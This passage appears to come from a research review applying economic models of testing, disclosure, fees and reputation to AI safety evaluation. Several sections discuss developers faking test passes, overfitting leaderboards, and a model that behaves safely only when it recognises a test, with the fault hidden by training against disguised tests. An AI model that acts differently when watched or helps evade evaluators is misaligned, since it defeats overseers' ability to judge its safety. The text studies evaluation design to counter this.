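An evaluator could also respond to retries by making the test harder. If only 1 percent of unsafe models and 50 percent of safe ones passed each attempt, 91 percent of passing models would be safe after ten hidden attempts, compared with 61 percent under the original test. But a developer that made a hundred attempts would still get an unsafe model through 63 percent of the time.

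A stricter standard can also encourage cheating. *The face value of arguments with and without manipulation* (Felgenhauer and Xu, 2021) studies a researcher who can repeat an experiment privately until it gives a publishable result, or fabricate one. If fabrication is impossible, demanding more precise experiments reduces the number of retries, because lucky results become rarer and each failure is more discouraging. If fabrication is possible, a stricter standard can either increase or decrease it.

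Suppose 40 percent of AI models are safe, and approval is worth 1 to the developer of a safe model and 0.8 to the developer of an unsafe one. An honest test costs 0.41 and faking a pass costs 0.875. If the regulator requires a test that is right 80 percent of the time, honest testing earns 0.006 on average and faking earns 0.005. The developer tests honestly, and the regulator makes the right decision 80 percent of the time. If the regulator requires 90 percent accuracy, honest testing loses 0.002 on average, so the developer fakes a pass. The regulator then approves every model and is right only 40 percent of the time. A stricter standard can therefore make the regulator's decisions less accurate, though the margins here are tiny because the numbers were chosen to make the developer nearly indifferent.

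Felgenhauer and Xu prove that the possibility of manipulation never raises the best pass mark. Perez-Richet and Skreta instead advise raising it, because in their model faking is harder the bigger the lie. In Felgenhauer and Xu's model, faking is equally hard whatever the pass mark, and a higher one only makes honest testing less attractive. An evaluator should therefore raise the pass mark only if doing so makes faking harder.

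A regulator should sometimes lower its threshold for approval during testing. *Experimentation and Approval Mechanisms* (McClellan, 2022) considers a regulator that relies on a company to pay for trials, as the American drug regulator does, when the company can quit at any time. The regulator should begin with a fixed threshold. If the results become so poor that the company is about to quit, the regulator should lower the threshold just enough to keep the company testing, and never raise it again. If the results fall below a certain point, it should reject the product. As a result, products approved after long testing are more likely to be bad than those approved quickly.

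If the company has private information about its product, the regulator may offer a fast track with a lower initial threshold. If results fall to a set level, the company loses the fast track and its threshold jumps. This is more likely to happen to a company that exaggerated its confidence, so the threat discourages exaggeration.

An AI evaluator that pays for its own tests doesn't need to lower its passing standard to keep testing going. The fast track seems easier to adapt to AI evaluation. A developer confident in its model could choose a short test, on the condition that failing it would lead to a longer and stricter one.

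### Charging for attempts

If a pass is worth $100 million, another attempt is worth $80 million to a developer that knows its model is safe and $10 million to one that knows its model is unsafe. A resubmission fee between $10 million and $80 million would deter only the developer with the unsafe model.

Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, analyse a similar effect in drug approval. A company knows how effective its drug is and decides whether to pay for a trial. The regulator sets a p-value threshold α, which is the probability that a drug no better than existing treatment will pass. If approval brings revenue *R* and the smallest permitted trial costs *C* in total, a company with such a drug breaks even at

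α = *C*/*R*

If the approval threshold is stricter than the one at which a company with an ineffective drug would break even, only companies with better drugs seek approval. Tightening it further keeps out some good drugs and no more bad ones. For a cancer drug with fixed costs of $648 million and revenue of $5 billion, the break-even threshold is about 0.13, before counting the cost of enrolling patients. Hossain and colleagues find that the usual threshold of 0.05 suits drugs with roughly the median revenue in their class.

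Their model covers the cost of one trial, so applying it to a fee for each retry is an inference. The right fee is hard to set because it depends on what a pass is worth to the developer. If a pass is worth $5 billion to a large AI company, the company could justify paying up to $500 million for a 10 percent chance of passing. No small company could pay that much, so the fee would have to rise with the developer's expected revenue.

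A developer also may not know whether its model is safe. In the original example, where a pass is worth $100 million, the developer's first attempt is worth $45 million. Failing that attempt is evidence that the model is unsafe, so a second attempt is worth only $23 million. A fee of $25 million would therefore lead the developer to stop after one attempt.

### Which result should count

An evaluator that reports scores must decide how to combine several attempts. Suppose luck moves a model's score up or down with a standard deviation of 5 points, and a developer can take the test up to twice for free. If the best score counts, it will exceed the model's true level by 2.8 points on average. If the last score counts, the average excess is still 2.0 points, because a developer that was lucky the first time does not take the test again. Averaging all attempts reduces the excess to 1.0 point.

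The rule also affects how hard people prepare. *Effort Matters in Score-Based Admissions* (Ling, Sen and Ziani, 2026) models students who can take the SAT twice. Some universities count a student's best complete sitting, while others use superscoring, which combines the best mathematics score with the best verbal score, even if they come from different sittings. Students never prepare more for the first sitting under superscoring, and often prepare less, but their final scores are higher because a lucky result in either section is kept. Under both rules, students prepare more for the first sitting if retaking the exam is more expensive.

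Superscoring AI models would have the same flaw as the separate tests that Qiu and Shan warn against, because the combined score could be one that no single model ever achieved.

Ling and colleagues also propose subtracting from each score the benefit expected from luck, given the number of attempts. In a simulation calibrated to 2025 SAT data, 76 percent of highly able students from the poorest fifth missed admission under superscoring, compared with 52 percent under this correction. The correction works only if the university knows how often each student took the exam.

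Averaging scores across attempts, or correcting for the number of attempts, makes sense when a developer resubmits the same model. If the developer has repaired the model, an average would penalise the new version for faults it no longer has. The evaluator should then score the new version separately and show the earlier scores beside it.

### Tests that can only pass or only fail a model

All these remedies require the evaluator to set rules in advance and keep to them. Cetemen and Dilmé's *Dynamic Test Design* (2026) studies a principal that cannot commit to future tests. In AI terms, a regulator can at any moment approve a model, reject it or continue testing at a cost. The developer knows whether its model is safe and can pay a running cost *c* to make an unsafe model behave like a safe one during testing.

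The regulator chooses how often each test produces conclusive results. Passes arrive at rate λ_G if the model behaves safely, and fails arrive at rate λ_B if it does not. Approval is worth *H* to the developer and rejection is worth *F*. An unsafe developer that does not imitate a safe one expects *V* from the rest of the process. It has no reason to start imitating as long as

λ_G(*H* − *V*) + λ_B(*V* − *F*) ≤ *c*

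The left side is what the unsafe developer would gain from imitation by getting passes and avoiding fails. If this gain exceeds *c*, the developer imitates and the test reveals nothing. The regulator therefore has a limited amount of information to divide between passes and fails.

An unsafe developer with poor prospects has little to lose from a fail, so the regulator can test hard for failures without provoking imitation. With *H* = 1, *F* = −1, *c* = 1.6 and *V* = −0.5, the regulator could use a fail rate of up to 3.2 or a pass rate of up to 1.07. If the developer's prospects are good, it has little to gain from a pass, so the regulator can test harder for passes. The regulator almost always does best with a test that can only fail a model or only pass it. In one of the paper's numerical examples, the regulator uses fail-only tests when it thinks the model is less than 34 percent likely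 to be safe and pass-only tests above that, but decides immediately if the probability is low or high enough.

Surviving a fail-only test is never enough for approval in this model. As approval came closer, an unsafe developer would have more to lose from failing and would begin to imitate a safe one. This is an argument against approving an AI system only because months of testing have found nothing wrong. Fail-only tests also make safe developers wait longer for a decision than unsafe ones, while pass-only tests do the reverse.

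A regulator that cannot commit weakens the test as time passes without news. If it could commit, it might keep the same test throughout, even when it was nearly certain of the answer.

The model is difficult to apply to AI because it requires a test that only safe behaviour can pass. Searching for jailbreaks resembles a fail-only test, since one successful attack proves that a flaw exists. No known test proves that an AI model is safe.

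### Feedback that keeps scores accurate

A developer that changes its model between attempts can also learn from each result. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) gives an extreme example from machine-learning competitions, where contestants submit predicted labels for a set of test items and receive a score. A contestant can submit many sets of random labels, keep those that score above 50 percent and take a majority vote among them. With 4,000 test items and 1,000 random submissions, the resulting labels should score about 61 percent, although the same vote would do no better than chance on new items.

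Their remedy, called the Ladder, releases a new score only if it beats the previous best by at least a margin η. Otherwise, the contestant sees the old score again. After *k* submissions on *n* items, with a suitable margin, the error in the best reported score is with high probability at most on the order of

(log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3)

If contestants see every score almost exactly, the attack can produce an error on the order of √(*k*/*n*) after *k* submissions on *n* test items. With 4,000 items, and ignoring constant factors, the attack's error can reach 0.5 after 1,000 submissions, while the Ladder's bound is 0.16 after 1,000 and 0.18 after a million.

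Less feedback permits more submissions because it limits how closely a contestant can adapt to the test items. When every score is visible, each submission can reveal something new. Under the Ladder, scores between 0 and 1 can improve by η only about 1/η times, and every other submission gets the same reply as the one before. The entire history of feedback therefore fits into about

(1/η + 2) log₂(4*k*/η)

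bits. A short history can lead the contestant to only a limited number of different models, and a test with enough items can measure all of them accurately. The number of submissions affects this limit only through its logarithm. A wider margin shortens the history further but leaves the published score out of date for longer, and the best margin balances the two errors.

Honest contestants seem to lose little. When Blum and Hardt applied a version of the Ladder to 1,785 submissions from a competition on the platform Kaggle, the ranking barely changed. That version calculates the margin from the submissions themselves, as roughly one standard error of the difference between two of them. If a chatbot's failure rate on 1,000 requests fell from 8 to 7 percent because 30 answers improved and 20 got worse, the margin would be 0.7 points, so the developer would see the new score.

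*Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) describes an attack that biases the original Ladder and shows that adding random noise protects against it. The noise also improves the error bound, so halving it takes about 5.7 times as many items instead of eight. It is harder to prevent participants from using several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds. If an AI company submitted ten variants under separate names, the evaluator could therefore need a test ten times as long.

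The Ladder protects only the accuracy of a score on a given kind of item, so it does not stop developers from specialising in the hazards that the test covers.

### Feedback that helps developers repair models

A developer whose score does not change under the Ladder cannot tell whether its latest repair did nothing or made the model worse. Such limited feedback can make safety work unprofitable. Suppose a model fails because of one of five equally likely weaknesses. Repairing any one of them costs 0.3, a retest costs 0.1 and a pass is worth 1. A developer told only that its model failed must try the repairs one by one. This takes three attempts and costs 1.2 on average, more than a pass is worth, so the developer gives up. If the evaluator identifies the weakness, one repair and one retest cost 0.4, and the developer fixes the model. A retest fee is much less likely to discourage repair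 when the evaluator also provides a diagnosis.

A diagnosis can also discourage effort. In *Diagnostic Feedback under Hidden Task Difficulty* (2025), Izgarshev and Lukyanov study an evaluator that can pay to reveal an agent's ability before the agent decides whether to work. Their diagnosis applies to AI only indirectly, as information about how close a developer is to meeting a standard, because it does not identify a fault to repair.

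Suppose 70 percent of developers are strong and 30 percent are weak, and none knows which it is. Effort is worthwhile to a developer only if it adds more than 0.4 to its chance of passing. It adds 0.6 for developers close to the standard and 0.2 for those too far below or comfortably above it.

| Standard | Who works without a diagnosis | Average gain | Who works with a diagnosis | Average gain |
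|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demanding (strong developers are close to it) | Everyone | 0.48 | Strong developers | 0.42 |
| Modest (weak developers are close to it) | No one | 0 | Weak developers | 0.18 |

Developers work harder after learning that their ability is high if the standard is demanding, and after learning that it is low if the standard is modest. Diagnosing every developer does harm under the demanding standard because weak developers learn that they have little chance of meeting it and stop working.

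If only the evaluator knows how demanding the standard is, developers can also learn about it from the evaluator's decision to diagnose. When demanding standards are rare and a diagnosis is fairly expensive, the evaluator diagnoses only if the standard is demanding, so developers who receive a diagnosis infer that it is. Announcing that the standard is demanding would not convince them, because the evaluator would want to say so in either case to make them work. An AI evaluator that diagnosed only some failures might likewise lead developers to conclude that those hazards were especially hard to fix. It could avoid this by diagnosing every failure.

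### Diagnosing, retesting and recording

These results suggest a policy in which, after a failure, the evaluator tells the developer what kind of failure it found, tests the next version on fresh items, and adds the attempt to a public record. The developer of the chatbot that gave 80 unsafe answers to 1,000 requests would learn about the role-play weakness but not receive the 80 requests.

The Ladder's proof suggests why naming the kind of failure is a good compromise. Naming one of five kinds reveals about 2.3 bits of information, not much more than the single bit in a pass or fail. An exact score out of 1,000 reveals up to 10 bits, and a list of the 80 failed requests reveals about 400. If each resubmission is tested on fresh items, a developer gains nothing by patching only the requests that failed. But each new set of items also gives the model another chance to pass by luck, so the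 evaluator must record every attempt.

The evaluator should repeat the whole test after a repair, because training a model to resist role-play could make it worse at something else. New items help only if they vary enough that the developer cannot train for a common template. Writing varied items for each attempt is expensive, which is another argument for a retest fee. The new items must also be as difficult as the old ones, or a higher score could reflect an easier test.

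Keeping the record complete may be harder, because a developer could enter variants under different names or take the test through a subsidiary. The evaluator should therefore keep one record for each company. Private rehearsals are less of a concern, because luck in rehearsal will not carry over to fresh items. A developer that tests ten variants internally and submits the best one will keep only the real improvement, if any. Some companies may refuse to take part because a failure on the record would embarrass them, and a large retest fee would make that more likely.

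The policy works worst when a developer can respond to the diagnosis by hiding the fault. Suppose an evaluator reports that a model behaves safely only when it recognises a test. The developer could fix the underlying behaviour, or it could train the model until the evaluator's disguised tests no longer reveal the fault. Both would improve the result on new test items of the same kind, and the second might take much less work. For a fault like this, the evaluator should withhold how it found the problem and retest with a method the developer has not seen.

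## Models of reputation and the decision to be tested

A developer that expects an embarrassing result can decline to be tested, and a policy of recording every failed attempt gives it another reason to decline. An evaluator without the legal power to require testing therefore needs a disclosure policy that developers will accept. That policy may differ from the one that would best motivate developers to build safer models if testing were mandatory.

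In the simplest theory, a developer gains nothing by declining to be tested. Suppose models' safety is spread evenly from 0 to 1, every developer can prove its model's safety for free, and the audience pays an amount equal to the safety it expects. If all developers kept silent, the audience would value each model at 0.5, so those with better models would publish their results. The remaining models would then average 0.25, so developers above 0.25 would publish too, and so on until only the developer with the worst model had nothing to gain by publishing. Economists call this unravelling. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, trace it to papers by Grossman and Milgrom from 1981, and cite later work on why it stops.

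One reason a developer may decline testing is the expense and disruption. If its model is middling, the improvement in its reputation may not justify them, so observers can no longer infer that an untested model is among the worst. For an AI company, testing could take up staff time, delay a release and risk exposing confidential systems.

Unravelling also stops if some developers have no result to publish and the audience cannot tell which ones. Suppose one developer in five has none, perhaps because its test broke down. Those developers' models average 0.5, which raises the audience's estimate of every silent model to 0.31. Developers with results below 0.31 therefore do best by keeping quiet. Together with the developers that have no result, they make up about 45 percent of all developers.

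### Grades that persuade developers to take part

Coarse grades can attract developers who would not apply for exact scores. *Coarse Grades* (Harbaugh and Rasmusen, 2018) models a certifier that wants the public to learn as much as possible but cannot force anyone to apply. Sellers know their own quality, and applying has a fixed cost.

Suppose models' safety is spread evenly from 0 to 1, a model is worth its expected safety, and testing costs the developer 0.4. If the evaluator publishes exact scores, a developer whose model scores 0.8 earns 0.4 after the cost of testing, which equals the average value of the untested models below it, so only the top 20 percent apply. If the evaluator announces only whether a model reaches 0.5, a model that passes is worth 0.75 and an untested one 0.25. The difference of 0.5 exceeds the cost of testing, so every developer above 0.5 applies, including those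 that barely pass.

The table shows how much variance in safety the audience still cannot account for. Without any testing, it would be 0.083.

| Policy | Tested, if testing costs 0.4 | Remaining variance | Tested, if testing costs 0.1 | Remaining variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact scores | 20% | 0.043 | 80% | 0.0007 |
| Pass mark of 0.5 | 50% | 0.021 | 50% | 0.021 |
| Pass label, with exact scores at the top | 60% | 0.011 | 90% | 0.0002 |

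The pass mark beats exact scores only if testing costs more than about 0.31, nearly a third of the difference in value between the best and worst models. The mixed policy does better than either. When testing costs 0.4, models between 0.4 and 0.8 get a plain pass under this policy, and those above 0.8 get exact scores. Harbaugh and Rasmusen prove that when applying is costly and voluntary, the most informative policy is always either pass/fail or this mixture, never exact scores alone.

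Publishing exact scores can even deter every developer from being tested. If safe models are more common than unsafe ones, untested models have a fairly good reputation, so even a top score improves a model's reputation only a little. In an example where the number of models at each safety level is proportional to that level and testing costs 0.5, no developer would apply for an exact score, but 89 percent would apply for a pass-fail test with a pass mark of one third.

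This model fixes each product's quality, so it measures information but not effort. A policy that draws in more developers could still give them little reason to improve. Under the mixed policy, a developer at 0.5 gains nothing by improving to 0.7, although it would gain 0.2 by improving to 0.8.

Environmental labels fit the theory quite well. Harbaugh and Rasmusen found that only five of 174 voluntary labels in rich countries had exact grades or more than a few levels, while all five mandatory labels had fine or exact grades. Camera reviewers, who don't need manufacturers' permission, also tend to publish detailed scores. By the same logic, an AI evaluator has little reason to use coarse grades for a model that anyone can query or download. It may have to offer coarser grades when it needs a developer's consent, for instance to examine internal safeguards.

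Several coarse grades can be useful when companies start with different reputations. A silver label may be worth the cost of testing to an unknown start-up but not to a company that the public already considers safe. A gold label gives the trusted company a reason to apply too.

### Pass marks that developers choose

In DeMarzo and colleagues' model, the seller initially does not know its product's quality. It privately chooses a test, then decides whether to disclose the result. Any test may produce no usable result, so a seller with a bad result can claim it has nothing to report. Buyers learn which test the seller chose only if it discloses the result.

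In the example where one test in five produces no result, developers might also be able to choose among pass/fail tests with different pass marks. If the audience expected a pass mark of 0.57, it would value an uncertified model at 0.35. A developer could then secretly choose an easier test with a pass mark of 0.35, which would raise its model's expected price from 0.50 to 0.52, because any model above 0.35 is worth more with a certificate than without one. Once the audience anticipates easier tests, it values uncertified models less, and the pass mark falls further. The pass mark settles at 0.31, where it equals the value of an uncertified model.

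Developers gain nothing from this on average, because the audience adjusts its expectations and the average price returns to 0.50. In general, sellers choose the test that makes silence look worst, which DeMarzo and colleagues call the minimum principle. Only results that a seller would hide affect the value of silence, so grading passing products more finely gives sellers no further advantage. Sellers will choose a simple pass/fail test if it costs less or is more likely to produce a result.

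A planner who wants prices to reflect quality would set a higher mark. In the example, a model at 0.4 passes and sells for 0.65, the average value of passing models, although it is much closer in safety to the silent models. The ideal mark, 0.57 in this case, is halfway between the prices of passing and silent models. Raising the mark to this level reduces the remaining variance from 0.054 to 0.041. When testing is costly, a small increase in the mark also saves money, because fewer sellers pay to be tested.

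DeMarzo and colleagues hold quality fixed, so they do not show that the planner's mark would produce safer models. The mark probably helps, however, because it raises the price difference between disclosing a pass and staying silent from 0.35 to 0.43. Their analysis also gives a reason to doubt a developer's choice of test even when the evaluator grades honestly. A regulator could let developers choose their evaluator but set a minimum pass mark for all evaluators.

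### Fear of rejection and laxer evaluators

Scientific journals do not publish lists of the papers they reject, and a rejected author usually tries a less demanding journal. *Fear of Rejection?* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2013) uses journals as its main illustration of a market in which sellers choose their certifier. Sellers don't know the quality of their own product, and they choose between strict certifiers, which approve only high quality, and lax ones, which also approve lower quality.

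Suppose a model has a 40 percent chance of meeting the strict standard, which would make it worth $100 million. Otherwise it meets only the lax standard and is worth $50 million. Tests are free and accurate, but going to a second evaluator delays the launch and costs a tenth of the model's value.

If every developer went straight to the lax evaluator, its label would be worth $70 million, the average value of all models. When rejections are secret, one developer could earn more by trying the strict evaluator first. It would earn $100 million if it passed and $63 million if it failed, or about $78 million on average. Others would follow. The lax label would then mean that the strict evaluator had rejected the model, and the label's value would fall to $50 million. Developers would average $67 million, less than if they had all gone to the lax evaluator.

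If the strict evaluator published its rejections, a developer that failed its test would get only $50 million for the lax label, less the cost of delay. Trying the strict evaluator first would therefore bring in $67 million on average, while going straight to the lax one would bring in $70 million. If developers settle on the outcome that is best for them, none would take the strict test.

In this example, publishing rejections helps developers, but buyers know less because every model has the same label. Publishing also removes the financial reward for safety. When rejections are secret, a model that meets the strict standard earns $55 million more, after the cost of delay, than one that does not. When rejections are published, every developer uses the lax evaluator, so both models earn the same. Farhi and colleagues prove that when sellers can invest in quality, publishing rejections never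 raises quality and sometimes lowers it.

This is a serious objection to putting every failed attempt on a public record. The earlier case for a record depended on developers being able to retake one evaluator's test until they passed by luck. Here the tests are error-free, and the danger is that developers avoid the strict one. A record therefore works best if developers have no lax alternative, for example because a regulator or a large customer accepts only the strict test.

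An evaluator could also test a model once and report whether it met each standard. Developers in the example would then avoid the delay and average $70 million before paying for the more detailed assessment. If rejections would otherwise be secret, developers would prefer this to trying two evaluators as long as the extra detail cost less than $3 million. A model that met the strict standard would still earn $50 million more than one that did not.

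If a delay reduced a model's value by more than about 29 percent, developers would go straight to the lax evaluator even when rejections were secret. AI models lose value quickly as newer ones appear, so a strict evaluator may need to work fast to attract any applicants.

According to Farhi and colleagues, certifiers hide rejections mainly because sellers choose the certifier, whether sellers or buyers pay. Colleges choose which entrance exams to accept, which probably explains why some exams have disclosed earlier attempts. This suggests that who appoints an AI evaluator may matter more than who pays it.

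### How a rating should treat past results

A developer's reputation also depends on its earlier models. In *Motivational Ratings*, Hörner and Lambert (2020) study a worker whose results depend on ability, effort and luck. The market pays in advance for the performance it expects, so the worker makes an effort now to appear more able later. For AI developers, ability would be a company's lasting competence at making models safe.

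The market gradually learns the worker's ability, and each new result then matters less. After *t* results, one extra point in any of them changes the market's estimate of ability by

1 / (*t* + 1/Σ)

Here Σ is the initial uncertainty about ability, relative to the luck in each result. If Σ is 1, an extra point in the first result raises the estimate of ability by 0.50 points, but an extra point in the tenth raises it by only 0.09. Effort therefore fades as a reputation, good or bad, becomes established. In this model, the market pays the same for each extra point of perceived ability. If customers instead bought only from companies above some level of trust, a company far below that level would have even less reason to try.

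An evaluator can counter this by giving old results less weight. Limiting what the audience remembers also lets a company rebuild a lost reputation. In a three-period example from Hörner and Lambert, the rater combines the first two results into the rating for the third period. The table applies their formulas to a worker who values each period half as much as the one before, with Σ equal to 6.

| Rating for the third period | Weight on first result | Weight on second result | Total effort |
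|---|---|---|---|
| What the market would infer from both results | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Latest result only | 0 | 1 | 0.86 |
| Rating that maximises effort | −0.35 | 1.35 | 0.87 |

Equal weights estimate ability most accurately because they average out luck. They motivate an impatient worker less because averaging reduces the reward for work in the second period. The best rating in this case gives the first result a negative weight, so it in effect grades improvement. If the worker is patient or ability is less uncertain, both weights are positive.

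The gain from a negative weight is small and depends on the audience not seeing the earlier rating. AI scores stay on the internet, so customers could look up a company's old results and work out its latest one. An evaluator could more easily put recent results first and remove scores for models no longer in use. New training methods and staff also change a company's competence, which keeps the audience uncertain and prevents effort from fading completely.

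Hörner and Lambert also find that separate scores can motivate a worker less than a combined one. Suppose one measure depends only on effort and another only on ability. If the rater publishes both, the market looks only at the ability measure, because it has already worked out how much effort to expect, so the worker has no reason to make an effort. When Σ is 3 and the worker values the next period at 90 percent of the present one, a single score with a weight of two thirds on the effort measure raises effort from zero to 0.68. The efficient level is 1.

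The model fits AI poorly in one respect. Customers buy a particular AI system, whose safety depends on the work that went into it, and they may not be able to guess how much work the developer did. If they can't, evidence of that work would be valuable to them on its own, as in Camboni and Carnehl's tests of investment.

### What an evaluator gains from revealing little

In the models so far, the evaluator wants either safety or an informed public, but many evaluators also need income. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) shows that a certifier without competitors may earn the most by revealing only whether quality exceeds a minimal standard, and that it can still keep much of the value of the trade.

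Suppose models' safety is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a lone evaluator certifies every developer that pays a fee of 0.5. If the audience assumes that any developer without a certificate has the worst possible model, every developer will pay to avoid that judgement. Certified models are then worth 0.5 on average, so the evaluator collects all the value. Unravelling brings every developer to be tested, but the audience learns nothing because they all get the same certificate.

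Competition between certifiers can lead to full revelation, as in Lizzeri's model. It can also encourage sellers to shop for favourable ratings, as in a model by Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro described in *Motivational and informational financial ratings* (Chaigneau and Sahuguet, 2025).

If every model received a certificate, the certificate would give developers no reason to make safer models. In *Provision of Quality and Certification Intermediaries*, Albano and Lizzeri (1997) let producers choose their quality and show that the amount of information a certifier discloses strongly affects both its profit and the quality producers supply. A profit-seeking certifier has to reveal something, because otherwise there would be no quality to certify. Quality is higher than it would be without a certifier, but lower than it would be with full information.

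*Informational opacity and honest certification* (Pollrich and Wagner, 2013) shows why, using a similarly structured model in which producers invest to raise the chance of high quality and the certifier charges a flat fee. Suppose a safe AI model is worth 1, an unsafe one is worth nothing, and making a model safe with probability *e* costs *e*². If tests are free and exact, a developer chooses *e* = 0.5. An evaluator that maximises its revenue charges 0.5, which only developers with safe models pay. A developer therefore expects to keep only half the value of a safe model and chooses *e* = 0.25. The fee halves the number of safe models, even though every published result is true.

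### Capture and lenient grading

An evaluator can also sell a better label than an AI model deserves, which economists call capture. In Pollrich and Wagner's model, only the certifier's fear of losing future business prevents this. If buyers discover a false certificate, they stop trusting the certifier, and it earns nothing from then on.

In the example with a fee of 0.5, the evaluator's honest income averages 0.125 per model. A developer with an unsafe model would pay up to 1 for a false certificate. The evaluator therefore stays honest only if its future income is worth at least 1 today, or eight times its average income per model. A young evaluator that doubts it will survive long enough to earn that income is strongly tempted to cheat.

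Vaguer labels can reduce the temptation by making a false label less valuable. The evaluator could withhold its top label from 43 percent of safe models, chosen at random, and give them the same lower label as unsafe ones. With a fee of 0.125 from every developer, it would earn the same income, and a quarter of models would still be safe. An unsafe developer would pay only 0.875 more than the ordinary fee for a false top label, so seven times the average income would be enough to keep the evaluator honest. The gain is small, and the rule denies many safe models the label they earned. Pollrich and Wagner find that full disclosure is the most profitable policy for a certifier patient enough to be trusted with it, and that less precise rules help only when the certifier is moderately patient.

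Opacity also makes leniency harder to detect. If an evaluator promises exact results, or reserves its top label for safe models, one unsafe model rated safe exposes it. An evaluator that openly lets some unsafe models through can blame bad luck. If 30 percent of models are safe, the earlier policy of passing every safe model and one in three unsafe models means that about 44 percent of passing models are unsafe. If the evaluator secretly passed two in three unsafe models, the figure would be about 61 percent. Outsiders would need to learn the true safety of about 34 passing models before the difference reached twice the standard error. AI evaluators test few models a year, and a dangerous flaw may take a long time to appear, so the leniency could go unnoticed for years.

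Chaigneau and Sahuguet cite several studies in which fees from the rated company lead to inflated ratings. The obvious remedy is to have the audience pay instead of the developer, but in their own model this leaves managers with little incentive to work hard. Investors will pay for information about a company's fixed quality, which they can use to trade profitably, but not for evidence of effort, because they already anticipate how hard its managers will work. A rating that the company buys can combine both kinds of evidence and raise effort.

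That result assumes that the agency reports honestly whoever pays, but the main doubt about ratings that companies buy is whether it does. The result also concerns information that traders use privately. An insurer that set premiums by a model's measured safety would, by contrast, reward improvements directly. For AI, the result is a reason for caution about evaluations that investors buy and keep to themselves, but it does not show that developers should pay for evaluations. Pollrich and Strausz (2024), in *The Irrelevance of Fee Structures for Certification*, also caution against regulating fees alone. They find that a certifier can offset restrictions on its fees by changing what it discloses, leaving its profit and the efficiency of trade unchanged.

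### Which policies survive without commitment

Most of the policies in earlier sections depend on the evaluator's commitment to them. Exact disclosure requires the fewest promises, because the evaluator has nothing to hide and outsiders can compare its scores with how models behave in use. The evaluator can still be captured, since a false score can be very valuable, but a false score is easier to expose under this policy.

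A coarse grade unravels if developers receive their exact results and can prove them. In the case where pooling the top two of three results best rewarded effort, developers with either result earned about 1.22. One with the best result can now earn 2 by publishing it, so it will. The audience will then infer that the others with that grade have the middle result, and they will earn 1. The grade has in effect become exact, so it rewards effort less.

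The same problem affects the pass mark of 2, which raised average safety when developers controlled their models' safety exactly. If a developer whose model has a safety level of 1 could publish that score, it would get credit for it and no longer need to build to 2. An evaluator that wants coarse grades must therefore withhold exact scores from developers or forbid developers to publish them. Harbaugh and Rasmusen note that certifiers such as Underwriters Laboratories, which tests products for safety, typically keep exact results confidential. Under such a rule, an evaluator can still give a developer a diagnosis that describes the fault without certifying a score.

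A disclosure policy is easier to sustain if the evaluator sets a minimum standard and publishes exact scores only for models that meet it. Developers whose models pass have nothing to add to the published scores, so the evaluator only has to keep the scores of failing models confidential. As Xiao observed, an evaluator that cares only about quality has no reason to change a verdict afterwards. An evaluator that depends on developers for fees or access does have a reason, especially when a model scores just below the minimum.

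Policies that rely on chance are the most fragile. They include publishing full assessments for only some developers, approving a fraction of models with low scores, and passing one unsafe model in three. An evaluator can favour a developer and claim that the result was random, and no single case would prove otherwise. The evaluator could prevent this by drawing the outcome in public.

Even an honest evaluator may struggle to earn trust. Farhi and colleagues describe a lax certifier that wants to start giving finer grades. Sellers hoping for its top grade go elsewhere if they doubt that buyers will believe it, so the certifier can never show that its grades are accurate. A new AI evaluator could avoid this problem by first testing models that anyone can access, since it would not need developers to apply.

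Publishing failures is also hard to sustain, because developers prefer evaluators that keep quiet. An evaluator can make it harder for itself to stay silent by announcing each test before it begins, with the developer's name and the date results are due. The audience would then notice a missing result and could treat it as a bad one. This restores some of the pressure to disclose that drives unravelling, but a developer worried about failing might refuse to allow the announcement.

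## Simulated markets and laboratory experiments

The models so far involve a few parties that respond exactly to their incentives. Real test results reach customers, investors, regulators and journalists, who also react to one another. Economists can rarely solve a model with so many parties, but they can simulate the market on a computer. The results then depend on the rules they write for the simulation. Laboratory experiments use simpler markets with real people, who may overlook an incentive or compete less fiercely than a model assumes.

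### A simulated market for AI models

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* simulates six AI companies, an evaluator, a regulator, a media outlet, four types of funder and 51 groups of customers over 40 monthly rounds. Each company's model has its own level of reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and ability to act as an agent. Each of the 13 benchmarks and each customer group weights these abilities differently. Companies never see a benchmark's exact weights, but they learn about them from their scores and invest accordingly. On average, the benchmarks give reasoning and coding more weight than customers do, so a company that pursues high scores neglects some of what customers need.

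With this many parties, the simulation can show how an event's effects spread through the market. In one run, a critical incident reduced the leading company's market share by 36 percentage points in a single round. The regulator ordered an audit of the company five rounds later, and by the end of the run its market share had recovered to about 68 percent.

The researchers ran one version in which fixed rules made every decision, with 50 runs per condition. In another, with 10 runs per condition, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 decided for the companies, the funders and the regulator. They compared five levels of test privacy:

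- all 13 benchmarks public
- eight public, three partly private and two private
- mostly private
- all private, with weights that differ somewhat from those of the public versions
- private reporting, with the same weights as the public versions

For each benchmark, the study measured the gap between a company's published score and the satisfaction of the customers whose needs best match what the benchmark tests. When all the benchmarks went from public to private, the gap shrank on ten and widened on three: Instruction Following, Clinical Reasoning and Legal Reasoning. The gap on these three widened in all ten runs with the language model. Under fixed rules, it also widened slightly on a fourth benchmark.

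The Clinical Reasoning benchmark shows how a private test can mislead customers more than a public one. It mainly measures knowledge, with a weight of 0.65. The 13 benchmarks together reward reasoning more than knowledge, so companies improve their models' reasoning. The private version of Clinical Reasoning gives knowledge less weight and reasoning more, which raises scores even though the models are no better at clinical work.

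Suppose a model scores 50 for knowledge and 80 for reasoning, and only these two abilities count. With weights of 0.65 and 0.35, its benchmark score is 60.5. With equal weights, it is 65. If customers' satisfaction is 58 in both cases, the gap between the benchmark score and satisfaction grows from 2.5 points to 7.

Secrecy by itself did not cause this pattern in the simulation. Private results appear three rounds late and contain more noise, but when they used the same weights as the public versions, each benchmark's gap widened in only 40 to 70 percent of runs, roughly what chance would produce. The researchers also scored the models that companies had built by the end of each run with both sets of weights, which reproduced the direction of the change on all 13 benchmarks. In the runs with fixed rules, the change in scoring accounted for 93 to 96 percent of the shift in the gap, and changes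 in the models themselves had an effect indistinguishable from zero on 11 benchmarks.

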